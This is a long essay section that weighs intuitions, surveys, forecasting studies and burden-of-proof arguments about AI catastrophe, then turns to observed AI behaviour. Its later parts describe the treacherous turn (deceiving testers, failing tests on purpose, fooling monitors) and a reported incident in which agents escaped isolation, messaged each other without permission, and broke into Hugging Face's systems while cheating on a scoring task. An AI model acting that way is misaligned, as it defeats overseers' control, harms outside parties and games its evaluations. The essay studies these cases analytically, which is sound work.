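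Field found that experts' opinions fell into two clusters: some see AI as a controllable tool, and others see it as an agent that may escape control. Those who knew the AI safety literature were more likely to be in the second group. Only 15% of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors) thought we could always switch off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that much scepticism comes from not having read the research.

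That may be so, but people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about its dangers, and the survey can't show which explanation is right. It also included only ten safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship that funded the study. These researchers knew less than the other respondents about some standard machine learning ideas. So people who have read the arguments about superintelligence are more worried than people who know how to build the systems, and either group could be called "informed". Opinion within each group is also too divided for the strong reading to count as a datum.

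### Suspect sources of fear

Moore believed he had hands because he could see them, and sight is usually reliable about such things. Beliefs about future AI come from something closer to forecasting, which even specialists do unreliably. In 2016, AI Impacts' respondents gave 2061 as the year by which machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. By the end of 2024, the estimate had moved to 2042. A similar-sounding question, about automating every occupation, produced an estimate of 2098. Definitions and wording may explain part of the gap between the two questions, but the researchers who ran the survey do not know why it is so large.

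Wording mattered less for the question about the risk of catastrophe. Answers to the general version averaged 18.3%, almost the same as the average across all three versions. But consistent answers can still be wrong if everyone relied on the same bad source.

Someone making a debunking argument tries to show that a belief comes from a source that would produce it whether or not it were true. If a newspaper prints a storm forecast every morning, today's forecast is no evidence of a storm. There may still be a storm, but you would need other evidence, such as the look of the sky, to find out.

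Maciej Ceglowski makes several arguments of this kind in a 2016 talk published on Idle Words. He compares people who fear superintelligence to nine-year-olds camping in the back garden, who play with torches and are frightened by their own shadows on the tent. In his view, clever, ambitious people in technology imagine a mind like theirs with far more power, and so expect it to want to run the world. He also sees the belief as a religion, with an all-powerful being, an approaching apocalypse and a need for donations. Within this community, he says, people gain credit for outlandish ideas because holding them shows the courage to follow an argument to the end.

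Science fiction is another obvious possible source of the intuition. Most people saw machines turn on their makers in films long before they read an argument about it, and even Turing, when he said in 1951 that we should expect machines to take control, referred to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. This is a fair reason to distrust a mental picture of robots at war with humanity, but it does little to weaken an argument that can be checked without that picture. Novelists also wrote about people travelling to the moon long before engineers sent them there, and nobody could have worked out from the novels whether the rockets would fly.

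The charge of projection is stronger against some worries than others. If someone expects AI to compete with us because people and animals compete, their belief comes from a suspect source, and they should give it up unless they find another reason. Russell's coffee-fetching robot is a different case because the example doesn't depend on rivalry or pride.

Ceglowski also projects human traits onto machines when he argues against the danger. He says a superintelligence might fall into despair, write poems about paper clips or waste its time in online arguments, and he cites a brilliant roommate who did little except play video games. He is joking, but these are also his reasons for doubting that a very intelligent machine would pursue a goal relentlessly. Another of his arguments supports the worried side. He says that people cannot even build a secure webcam, so they have no hope of giving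 a self-improving machine values that stay fixed. He means this as a criticism of those who think they can make superintelligence safe, but if he is right, it is also a reason not to build one.

Selection is a more serious problem. Suppose 10,000 people read a case for AI danger and it convinces 200 of them, who go on to work on AI safety. A survey of people in the field would find nearly all of them worried, but a bad argument might also convince 2% of its readers. We would need to know what the other 9,800 thought.

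In 2026 the non-profit Palisade Research published a series of interviews with twelve current and former staff of leading AI companies. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about one half. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more and called that an absurdly high number. Palisade acknowledges that the sample is not representative. It approached people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to accept, and safety teams are overrepresented. The interviews show that some well-placed people are very worried, but not how common such worry is among their colleagues.

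### Suspect sources of optimism

Optimists have reasons for their belief that are unrelated to whether it is true. Companies and their investors stand to make enormous amounts of money from AI that people trust, and staff may find it uncomfortable to think that the work they are paid for threatens everyone. SMARTmania reports that when the conversation turned to marketing in the Palisade interviews, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her. It is hard to know which way to adjust for this, since an employee might play the danger down to protect the business, or talk it up because a product that could end the world sounds powerful.

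Habit is probably more important for most people. Every previous prediction of the end of the world has failed, and every ordinary year makes it easier to expect another. The feeling that things will go on as usual would be just as strong the year before a catastrophe, so the feeling alone is poor evidence that none is coming. Some optimism also comes from projecting *good* human qualities onto machines. A person who talks every day to a polite and patient chatbot may come to trust it as they would a colleague with those qualities.

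In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) come closest to cataloguing the debunking arguments against the sceptics. They sort doubts about AI risk by the mistake they think lies behind each one. Some sceptics assume that danger must be far off, some think we need not worry about intelligence because we do not understand it, and others say that more urgent problems should come first. Some of the replies are good. Sceptics have compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy answer that a better comparison is a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe. They also decline to guess whether any sceptic has a hidden motive.

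But a catalogue of mistakes cannot show that the sceptics are wrong. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy have to refute each doubt before they can treat it as an error that needs explaining, and their refutations vary in quality. One sceptic they discuss says that catastrophe requires a long chain of events, any of which might not happen. They say this is wrong because AI is already harmful and becomes more dangerous as it becomes more complex. That does not answer the point about the chain, which is close to the reasoning that led Carlsmith to his 5% estimate.

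So each side can explain away some of the other's confidence. If we discount all the suspect feelings, only arguments can support the strong reading or the claim that control will be easy. The weak reading loses less support, because it draws on people's experience of powerful strangers, which does not come from films or from working in AI safety, and because people can be cautious without being confident of anything.

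### Testing the effect of a frightening story

These debunking arguments make claims about psychology, so researchers could test some of them. Field did so on a small scale. He asked his experts to rate their agreement with nine statements about AI, gave each of them a randomly assigned short text, and then asked for their ratings again. The texts included a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, Stuart Russell's summary of the alignment problem, and an older warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy. For comparison, some experts read a *Wired* news article that did not mention existential risk.

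Readers' opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not enough to rule out chance, and the vivid scenario shifted them no more than the news article did. If a frightening story could easily produce a belief in AI danger, we might have expected a larger effect. Russell's calmer explanation did not change minds either, although readers rated it the most convincing of the four texts. One reader complained that a text contained "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

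Only 87 people reached this part of the survey, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. They were also experts, and many had presumably made up their minds already. Five minutes of reading is a poor stand-in for a childhood full of films, or for years among friends who all have the same fear. To test for projection, an experimenter could describe the same system to some people as a rival with ambitions and to others as a planning program, and compare how they judged the risk.

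### Whether the belief survives reflection

Field thinks his experts' resistance to new material is a sign of two settled worldviews. But a belief can also last because nobody has seriously challenged it, or because the person ignores every challenge. Many people know the accident statistics and are still afraid of flying. Lycan's last mark, the tendency to go on believing despite contrary evidence, fits such fears as well as it fits beliefs about hands, so it can't be enough to make a belief a datum.

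A belief passes the test of reflection if it still seems true after a person has understood the objections and taken them seriously. Ceglowski describes a belief of his that failed this test. Driving home at night through dark forests in Vermont, he would listen to a radio programme about conspiracies and sometimes pull over under a street light, convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him. He concluded that he was very easy to persuade. He now advises people to judge a strange belief partly from outside, by looking at who holds it and how they behave, even if they cannot fault the arguments. This advice is useful for someone who finds every new essay on AI convincing, but taken too far, it would let us dismiss any unusual group that happened to be right.

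The weak reading has held up under a good deal of reflection. Carlsmith still held it after writing a report on the subject, and even Pope and Belrose did not dismiss the risk entirely. Careful people who have reflected on the strong reading are divided over it. The outside readers of Carlsmith's report all worked through the same premises and still disagreed widely.

Ceglowski recounts that before the first atomic test, somebody asked whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. This was an intuition too, and a sensible one, because nitrogen nuclei can combine and release energy. Caution was right until physicists at Los Alamos did the calculation and found a satisfactory margin of safety, which they could trust because they understood the nuclear reactions fairly well. Anyone who then insisted that the figures must be wrong, because the bomb was obviously going to burn the sky,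 would have been treating a tested intuition as a datum. Nobody can yet do a calculation of that kind for superintelligence, so the case for caution stands, but anyone who says that disaster is probable lacks the figures that a physicist would have needed to say the same in 1945.

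## Rival common-sense starting points and the burden of proof

People who find the idea of AI catastrophe absurd also appeal to common sense. They say that people control the tools they make, that the world usually changes slowly, that predictions of doom nearly always fail, and that anyone can switch off a machine. Someone who worries about superintelligence starts instead from the idea that a more capable newcomer is a threat. Most of us find all five ideas somewhat plausible, so the worried person can't settle the matter by saying that hers is obvious.

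For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked 11 people who were sceptical about AI catastrophe and 11 who were concerned about it to spend eight weeks working out why they disagreed. The participants voiced versions of all five, and the sceptics gave some of the best statements of the reassuring ideas.

### Reasons for calm

People control many tools that outperform them. A crane is far stronger than its driver, and an autopilot holds a steadier course than most pilots, but neither is a rival to people, because people decide how to use it. The sceptics thought AI might well remain more like a tool than an agent, and affect the world much as the internet has. One accepted that a vastly superintelligent AI would take power, but still expected it to be friendly, because people would train it on human data and it would descend from earlier systems that had "grown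 up" among human values.

The obvious reply is that an AI agent would have plans, as a newcomer does and a crane does not, so our long and good experience with cranes may tell us little about AI agents.

The sceptics expected slow change because they had watched earlier technologies disappoint people. Self-driving cars could soon handle most of a journey, but took many more years to handle rare and awkward situations. The sceptics expected AI to follow the same pattern, with people still doing many important jobs after machines could do 95% of mental work. They also expected robots to lag behind software. One pointed out that if a new technology is going to be everywhere by 2030, shops should already be selling early versions of it. If all this is right, smarter-than-human AI will arrive over several generations, and people will have time to notice problems and fix them. Slow change can still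 be dangerous, however. Many large animals died out as humans spread across the world, even though that spread took thousands of years.

Predictions of doom have an even worse history than predictions of rapid change. Humans have survived for hundreds of thousands of years, and everyone who said the world was about to end has been wrong. In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (Marginal Revolution, 2023), the economist Tyler Cowen suggests that such predictions keep persuading people because it is easier to destroy than to create, so the longer we reason about an unfamiliar future, the more pessimistic we become. Explaining how a changed world would hold together is hard, whereas the case for destruction takes one word, "boom". Someone who accepts this can respond to the argument about newcomers without refuting it, by pointing out that earlier arguments for doom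 also sounded good.

Bostrom and Russell doubted that an off switch would work against a clever machine, but people who trust the switch need not assume they could outwit it. AI runs on chips that need electricity, cooling, spare parts and technicians. One sceptic doubted most stories of AI catastrophe because they knew "how hard it can be to keep [machines] running". A system that killed its technicians would soon stop working, unless robots had already replaced them. A concerned participant answered that an AI could bribe or blackmail people into doing physical work for it. People must also want to use the switch, and they might not if they depended on the system, just as nobody today would casually turn off the computers that run a country's banks.

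### Eight weeks of argument

These exchanges come from an adversarial collaboration, a study in which people who disagree work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose members include the psychologist Philip Tetlock, ran it in April and May 2023 and published the report in March 2024. The journal *Risk Analysis* published a version in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

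The institute had already held a forecasting tournament in 2022, in which the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predicting world events) gave 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other. Some readers thought the superforecasters had not spent enough time on the arguments, and the new study tested that explanation.

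The eleven sceptics, nine superforecasters and two experts, had all put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, had recommended many of them. The sceptics began with a reading list on AI risk and could question specialists from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the study and the median concerned participant 31.

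Everyone forecast the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant human extinction, or at least a million years with either a population below one million or a world economy below $1 trillion a year.

| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

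Forecasts moved only slightly, and little of that movement came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Another became somewhat less worried after learning more about how often other species died out when humans appeared, which is the record behind the intuition about newcomers.

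Most participants could summarise the other side's arguments well, so Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that misunderstanding explains the gap. They also doubt that different expectations about the next few years explain it. They and the participants proposed about 250 possible cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change people's forecasts. The one expected to bring the two sides closest together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

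The answer to another question would drive the sides further apart. The question was whether, by 2030, at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their own estimates of the risk. If they did, concerned participants would become much less worried, and if they did not, some of them would become more worried. The median sceptic would not change their forecast in either case. For the sceptics, the most informative question was whether superforecasters would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think people treat someone's change of mind as a sign of new evidence only when they already trust that person's reasoning.

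So the researchers looked for deeper differences. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, so they thought a rapid extinction was unlikely. The concerned group started from the fact that more intelligent species have often driven others extinct, so they thought we would be in trouble as soon as AI was much more capable than us. Both sides agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but the sceptics thought it extraordinary that AI would kill everyone after humans had survived for so long, while the concerned group thought it extraordinary that humans would go on living alongside something smarter.

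The two groups also trusted different kinds of reasoning. The sceptics distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps and wanted to see dangerous behaviour demonstrated. The concerned group thought history was a poor guide to something so new. One concerned participant described the contrast as "default-success", where sceptics list the things that must go wrong before humanity dies, against "default-failure", where worried people list the things that must go right for it to live.

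The choice of list can affect the estimate more than the numbers on it. Suppose four independent stages each have a 30% chance of going badly. If a catastrophe requires all four to go badly, its probability is 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. If one bad stage is enough, the probability is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. Two people could therefore agree about every stage and still differ as much as the two groups did. Which calculation is right depends on whether people could recover from a mistake at one stage, and that can't be determined from either intuition.

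### A disagreement about when

The gap shrank when the researchers asked about a longer period and a broader set of bad outcomes caused by AI or its misuse. Besides extinction, these included the loss of half the world's population and a fall in average well-being to below 4 on a scale of 10.

| Probability of at least one such outcome | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
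| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At some time in the next thousand years | 40% | 30% |

(These are medians for separate questions, so the columns do not add up exactly.)

Participants also estimated when AI would become the main force deciding what happens in the future, with at least as much power over humans as humans now have over other species. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Only three sceptics said "never". Most sceptics therefore expected AI to gain that much power eventually, although some participants did not think this would necessarily be bad.

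This makes it seem much less likely that the sceptics reject the newcomer intuition outright. They reject the claim that disaster is close, but someone who expects humans to lose their dominant position in the twenty-fifth century, and gives serious harm from AI a 30% chance, does not believe that machines are bound to remain tools. The agreement is limited because the bad outcomes included deliberate misuse by humans, which is not what people fear from an uncontrollable superintelligence. The median concerned participant gave a 12% chance that AI would intentionally wipe out humanity by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.02%.

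### How far to trust the study

Twenty-two people are too few to generalize from, and the researchers chose them because they disagreed strongly. People with less extreme views might have changed their views more. The median answer in AI Impacts' later survey of AI researchers, 10%, lies between the two groups' estimates, though the question also covered permanent disempowerment.

A future in which AI systems rule forever over eight billion comfortable people would be a loss of control, but it would not count as a catastrophe under the main question of the adversarial collaboration. One concerned participant lowered their forecast because they had come to expect an AI takeover in some cases where they had previously expected extinction. The study is therefore better evidence about how people disagree over extinction than about whether humans will keep control.

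Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that most research on forecasting covers events within about two years, and that there is no evidence that anyone can forecast technology well over many decades. Forecasts such as "if this happens, I will believe that" are even less reliable. After ten minutes' thought, the concerned group treated two deadly AI incidents before 2030 as one of the worst signs they could imagine, but after an hour the median member treated them as mildly reassuring.

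It is also not unusual for opponents to finish such a project without agreeing. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations whether anyone's beliefs had changed. About 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% said it was complicated. Many of those scholars could run an experiment together, but nobody could run one on the year 2100, so the lack of movement doesn't show that either side was stubborn.

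### Choosing between rival intuitions

We can ask how closely an intuition fits the case of superintelligence, how often it has been right, whether it depends on something already in dispute, and whether it bears on the probability of disaster or only on the stakes.

Scott Alexander's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a reply to Cowen on the blog Astral Codex Ten, shows how hard it is to judge which past cases fit a new one. An optimist can say that none of the hundred major inventions since the beginning of agriculture killed everyone, so the risk is about 0%. A pessimist can say that about a dozen human-like species have given rise to a more intelligent successor, which wiped them out each time, so the risk is about 100%. Alexander endorses neither figure. People on the forum LessWrong call this exchange "reference class tennis", after the term for a set of past cases used to predict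 a new one, and advise against it.

Still, some past cases are better comparisons than others. None of the hundred inventions could make a plan. The ancestral species are a doubtful comparison because a species that gradually turned into its successor was not wiped out by it, and many people alive today carry Neanderthal DNA. Employers may be a closer comparison, since they choose and train the agents they try to control. Roman emperors picked and paid the Praetorian Guard to protect them, and the guards murdered several of them. Most employees never turn on their employers like this, but they also have families, neighbours and the police to think about. Cases like these suggest that people usually control their agents, but not reliably, which is less reassuring than the record with inventions such as cranes.

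The record of failed doom predictions is weaker evidence against new ones than it looks, because nobody could have lived to record a correct prediction of human extinction. The record still gives us good reason to distrust prophets in general, but less reason to ignore a particular warning. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Rock is Strong* retells a story that shows why. A security guard in a dull building hears a noise every night, and each time he checks, it was the wind, so he learns to stop checking. If the building is robbed once in 15 years, he will be right on more than 99.9% of nights but will miss the robbery. He should still check when he hears breaking glass, however often the earlier noises were the wind.

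AI has a similar record, according to an argument quoted in a reader's comment on Astral Codex Ten. People worried about systems trained with 10²³ calculations, then about systems trained with 10²⁴, and both turned out to be safe. On this argument, each false alarm should make us trust the people who raised it a little less. But someone walking out across a frozen lake is also safe until the ice breaks, so the safety of earlier systems may not carry over to stronger ones. People who doubt that AI will be easy to control have the same worry about methods that developers have tested only on weaker systems.

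The belief that change is slow has held up well over centuries but poorly for recent AI. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters expected an AI system to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that a follow-up that September found the superforecasters had given only a 9.7% probability to AI test results that occurred. The sceptics could fairly reply that solving mathematics problems is a long way from running the world. But they based their low forecasts for 2100 partly on the belief that AI would progress slowly, and that belief has done badly so far.

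The idea that makers control their tools is the least independent of the dispute. The two sides disagree about whether advanced AI will behave like a tool, so an optimist who assumes it will has assumed the conclusion. Confidence in the off switch has the same weakness if it assumes that the machine will not resist or make itself indispensable. The point about electricity and technicians is more independent, since we can check how much a data centre relies on people without first deciding what an AI would want. The arguments from slow change and failed doom predictions don't depend on any theory about AI's goals. The newcomer intuition falls somewhere in the middle, because it doesn't depend on a theory of training but does assume that the newcomer will want something that conflicts with what we want.

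The intuitions also answer different questions. The intuition about a more powerful newcomer is mainly about the stakes, because such a newcomer could do us enormous harm. The failure of past prophecies bears on how likely this disaster is, not on how bad it would be. The intuition that change is slow is largely about timing, as the thousand-year forecasts show. Someone can therefore accept all three and conclude that superintelligence could be ruinous, that any given story of ruin is probably wrong, and that we may have longer than the pessimists think.

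I would not rank the newcomer intuition as more likely to be right than the others, which it would need to be to support the strong reading. But none of the others comes close to it on stakes. The reassuring intuitions are reason to doubt anyone who finds catastrophe obvious. Even together, though, they do not justify near-certainty that humans will keep control, because the ones with the best track records fit this case least well, and the off switch works only if people will be able and willing to use it.

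### Who has to prove what

When two starting points conflict, each side tends to tell the other to prove its case. Some people say anyone who predicts a catastrophe must show that it is coming, while others say anyone who wants to build a superintelligence must show that it is safe. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten calls this "null hypothesis football", because each side wants its view to win by default.

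Cowen puts the burden of proof on the pessimists. He argues that nobody foresaw what fire, the printing press or fossil fuels would lead to, and that nobody can foresee what AI will lead to either. He therefore recommends "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario is unlikely and extinction is one distant possibility among many. He concludes that "we should take the plunge".

Alexander uses the term "safe uncertainty fallacy" for the argument that because we have no idea what will happen, things will be fine. He asks us to imagine a starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. We would have no idea what the aliens aboard wanted, and nobody would find that reassuring. We could list a hundred things they might do, from studying us to buying uranium, but that would not reduce the chance of an attack to 1%, because the possibilities need not be equally likely. He also recalls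 doctors who said early in the coronavirus outbreak that there was no evidence of spread between people. Nobody had yet studied the question, and the virus did spread that way.

Alexander is right that ignorance is not evidence of safety. But his rule of assigning a probability of 50% under total uncertainty has a similar problem to the list of aliens' plans. "AI kills everyone" gets 50% if the only alternative is "it does not", but 25% if we split that alternative into three. He thinks people should argue for a specific number, and his own is 33%, but no number follows from ignorance alone.

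He also leaves out a large part of Cowen's case. Besides appealing to uncertainty, Cowen argues that the stable world most Americans grew up in is ending anyway, that AI could bring immense benefits and help with other dangers, and that if America waits, China may build it first. These are reasons for going ahead even if there is some risk. They can be challenged, since the end of one kind of stability does not make every new risk equally worth taking. Cowen is also less agnostic than he recommends being, because he expects the good from AI to outweigh the bad considerably.

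A burden of proof is different from a belief about what is true, because it reflects which mistake a society would rather make. A jury must acquit a defendant who is probably guilty if the prosecution has not proved guilt beyond reasonable doubt. A drug regulator can refuse to approve a medicine that is probably safe if the manufacturer has not tested it properly.

If a catastrophe would be 99 times as bad as losing the benefits of building superintelligence now, waiting is the better choice whenever the probability of catastrophe is above 1%, because 1% of 99 equals 99% of 1. If a catastrophe would be only nine times as bad, perhaps because delay would leave many people to die of curable diseases, the threshold rises to 10%. Two people who both put the risk at 5% can therefore disagree about whether to go ahead, because they weigh a catastrophe against the lost benefits differently. Very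 different forecasts can also support the same policy. One of the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance that 60% of humanity would die, since both were far too high.

Requiring proof of danger is especially risky when the proof may come only with the accident. The space shuttle *Challenger* is an example of this misplaced burden. The night before its launch in January 1986, engineers warned that cold weather could stop the rubber seals in its rockets from working. Their data was incomplete, and they could not prove the launch would fail. Managers went ahead, and seven people died. Some of the engineers later said they had felt pressure to prove the launch unsafe, when normally they would have had to show it was safe.

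Placing the burden of proof on the builders can also be unreasonable. Another reader on Astral Codex Ten imagined a fleet of alien warships coming to destroy Earth, with advanced AI as our only hope. There is no evidence that this is false, but nobody should speed up AI research because of it. A worry needs some support before others have to answer it. The danger of superintelligence has more support than the warships, partly because companies are trying to build superintelligence.

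Yudkowsky and Soares are sometimes accused of demanding a proof of safety, which they deny in *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*. They doubt that such a proof is possible even in principle, because real machines do not always behave as the mathematics describes. For example, a program without permission to change one part of a computer's memory can sometimes change it anyway by rapidly rewriting the cells on either side. They also approve of taking justified risks, but they claim that we should expect disaster at the present level of knowledge. They compare their warning to shouting that a car is heading for a cliff, rather than asking the driver to pull over because of a faulty seatbelt.

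This denial means they have to defend more than a burden of proof. If they asked only for evidence of safety, they could defend their position by pointing out that nobody has provided any. But they say that we would predictably die, which is a forecast, and the lack of a safety case does not support it.

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the non-profit Future of Life Institute released in October 2025, instead puts the burden of proof on those who want to build superintelligence. It calls for a ban on development until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it. Hinton and Bengio both signed. A person could sign without thinking that catastrophe is likely. Critics can object that scientists may never agree, so a temporary ban could become permanent, and that the statement gives no way to measure agreement. Someone could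 accept these objections to the policy and still think the risk is high.

One reason to ask for agreement is that several companies can each make the decision alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* discusses situations where a project goes ahead if even one party judges it worthwhile. If five companies each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that their superintelligence is safe, the chance that at least one of them makes the mistake is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Each company therefore has good reason to wait for the others to agree, even if it would avoid this mistake nine times in ten.

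A burden-of-proof rule about who must wait gives a reason for caution, but it does not support a Moorean shift. It cannot show that a premise in an argument for easy control is false, just as an acquittal does not show that the witnesses were lying. Rejecting such a premise requires evidence about how smarter-than-human agents would behave.

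## Whether observed AI behaviour can confirm or refute the claim

Nobody has yet built a superintelligence, so the closest evidence about how one would behave comes from the AI agents that companies already train and test. By the autumn of 2026 there was a good deal of this evidence, some of it alarming. Before looking at it, someone who believes in the danger should decide what she would expect to see if she were wrong.

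The weak reading becomes more likely if capable agents knowingly go beyond their instructions and their developers fail to notice. It becomes less likely if developers repeatedly and correctly predict how a new system will behave before they train it. The strong reading, which extends to near-certain loss of control, requires more evidence. It would gain support if agents sought lasting power, hid this from their testers, and did so more often as they became more capable, despite developers' attempts to train it out of them. It would lose support if such behaviour became rarer as systems improved. Demonstrations of dangerous behaviour should also matter to the sceptical forecasters, who had asked to see it before they would believe in it.

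Many people who worry about AI say that a dangerous AI would behave well until it was strong enough to stop pretending. If so, observed behaviour could be evidence that an AI is dangerous but not that it is safe.

### Danaher's comparison with sceptical theism

In his 2015 article *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, John Danaher compares this reply with one that some religious philosophers give to the problem of evil. In one version of the problem, a deer burns to death unseen in a forest fire. Its suffering seems to serve no greater good, so it probably serves none, and a perfectly good and all-powerful God would not have allowed it. Sceptical theists deny that the suffering is probably pointless just because it seems so. They say that humans understand very little of reality and God understands all of it, so the deer's suffering may serve a purpose that nobody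 could recognise.

Critics of Bostrom's case for danger reason similarly about AI. They suggest keeping a new system in a sealed, simulated world and releasing it only after it has behaved well in many trials. Bostrom answered in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a sufficiently intelligent AI with unfriendly goals might realise it could best achieve them by acting friendly at first. It would show its real aims only once "human opposition is ineffectual", a change he called the treacherous turn. Such an AI might also fail difficult tests on purpose, or adjust its thinking if it suspected programmers were watching. It might let them shut it down if it expected them to build a successor with similar goals.

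In both replies, the reason given for not drawing a conclusion from appearances is the contrast between a limited human observer and a far superior mind. Danaher is not sure how far Bostrom means to take his reply. Bostrom might accept some amount of testing as enough, but he uses the idea against several proposals for controlling AI and warns readers not to interpret it too narrowly.

Danaher sympathises with people who worry about AI, but he thinks this reply has unwelcome consequences. Critics of sceptical theism imagine a believer who finds a child tied to a tree and bleeding to death. If he cannot tell whether suffering serves a greater good, they argue, he cannot tell whether to help. The treacherous turn raises a similar problem, though only for beliefs about AI. If an AI could hide its abilities, one might be doing so already. Danaher's examples were Google's self-driving car and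 Watson, the IBM system that played a television quiz.

Danaher offers two opposite conclusions from this. One is that the idea is absurd and Bostrom should revise or abandon it. On this view, it resembles David Hume's point that past sunrises do not prove the sun will rise tomorrow, which everyone rightly ignores when making plans. The other is that Bostrom is right but not worried enough, and people should shut down all AI research and hope that no existing system is already dangerous. Danaher does not choose between them, but asks both sides to settle how probable a scenario must be before it should influence what people do.

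Good behaviour in a test can be better evidence than Bostrom suggests, because a system can fake it only if it has an aim that extends beyond the test, recognises that it is being tested, and can keep up the act without slipping. Nobody had reason to think that Watson could do any of this, so its good behaviour was good evidence. Bostrom is right that a clean record shows little about a system that can do all three very well.

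Bostrom also allows that there may be a short period in which an AI has thought of deceiving people but has not yet learned to hide the thought. Even so, anyone who expects a treacherous turn should also expect testers to catch some clumsy deception in weaker systems, and that prediction could turn out to be wrong. The reply makes the claim untestable when a person makes no such prediction and explains every good result, from any system, as more deception.

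### How much a passed test is worth

Suppose a reader thinks a new system is 60% likely to have aims its makers would hate. She believes that a system without such aims would pass a long safety test 99% of the time, and that a system with them would pass 90% of the time because it would usually recognise the test and behave well.

Out of 1,000 systems like this, 600 have bad aims, and 540 of those pass. Of the other 400, 396 pass. If the new system passes, it is one of 936 that do, and 540 of those have bad aims, so her estimate should fall from 60% to about 58%. If it fails, it is one of 64 that do, and 60 of those have bad aims, so her estimate should rise to about 94%.

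The strength of each result as evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the other is true. A pass favours safety by 0.99/0.90, or 1.1 to 1, and a failure favours danger by 0.10/0.01, or 10 to 1. The pass is very weak evidence, but it would be worthless only if systems with bad aims passed exactly as often as the others. Someone who would become more worried after a failure has to become at least slightly less worried after a pass.

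She can't treat the passes as independent evidence, however. Twenty independent passes would lower her estimate from 60% to about 18%, but a system that recognised the first test would probably recognise the rest, so she would learn very little from the later passes.

A better test would lower her estimate much more. If developers could read a system's reasoning well enough that only 30% of systems with bad aims passed, 180 of the 576 systems that passed would have bad aims, and a single pass would lower her estimate to 31%. Such tests may be possible for now. METR (2026) reported in June that the most advanced models worked through hard tasks in ordinary language, so monitoring their reasoning would probably work. The monitoring systems that companies used had caught many harmful actions, but they varied in quality, and a model could disable or fool them.

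### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents bypassed those controls, exchanged messages without permission and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release was mainly responsible.

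Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, investigated independently. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimates that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

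The agents were trying to get a passing score. Most had already got the answer by cheating, but they expected the scoring program to also check how they had got it. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. OpenAI's version did not make this check, so the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

The video-game boat that went round in circles collecting points had the same kind of fault. But the boat had no information about its designers' wish for it to win the race, whereas many of these agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on another company's systems, then went ahead after a second agent told it to and set a deadline. Others refused, including one that wrote "Clearly unethical. We won't" in its reasoning.

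The incident also counts against part of the argument that AI will be easy to control. Pope and Belrose expected training to remove unwanted plans because they waste a network's capacity. In one training run that contributed to the research model, OpenAI found that agents had increasingly probed for ways to cheat and that training had reinforced this behaviour. The probing was useful to the agents, so training had no tendency to remove it. Pope and Belrose were writing about secret plots to kill people, and nobody found one here, but the incident shows that training can strengthen behaviour developers would have wanted to stop.

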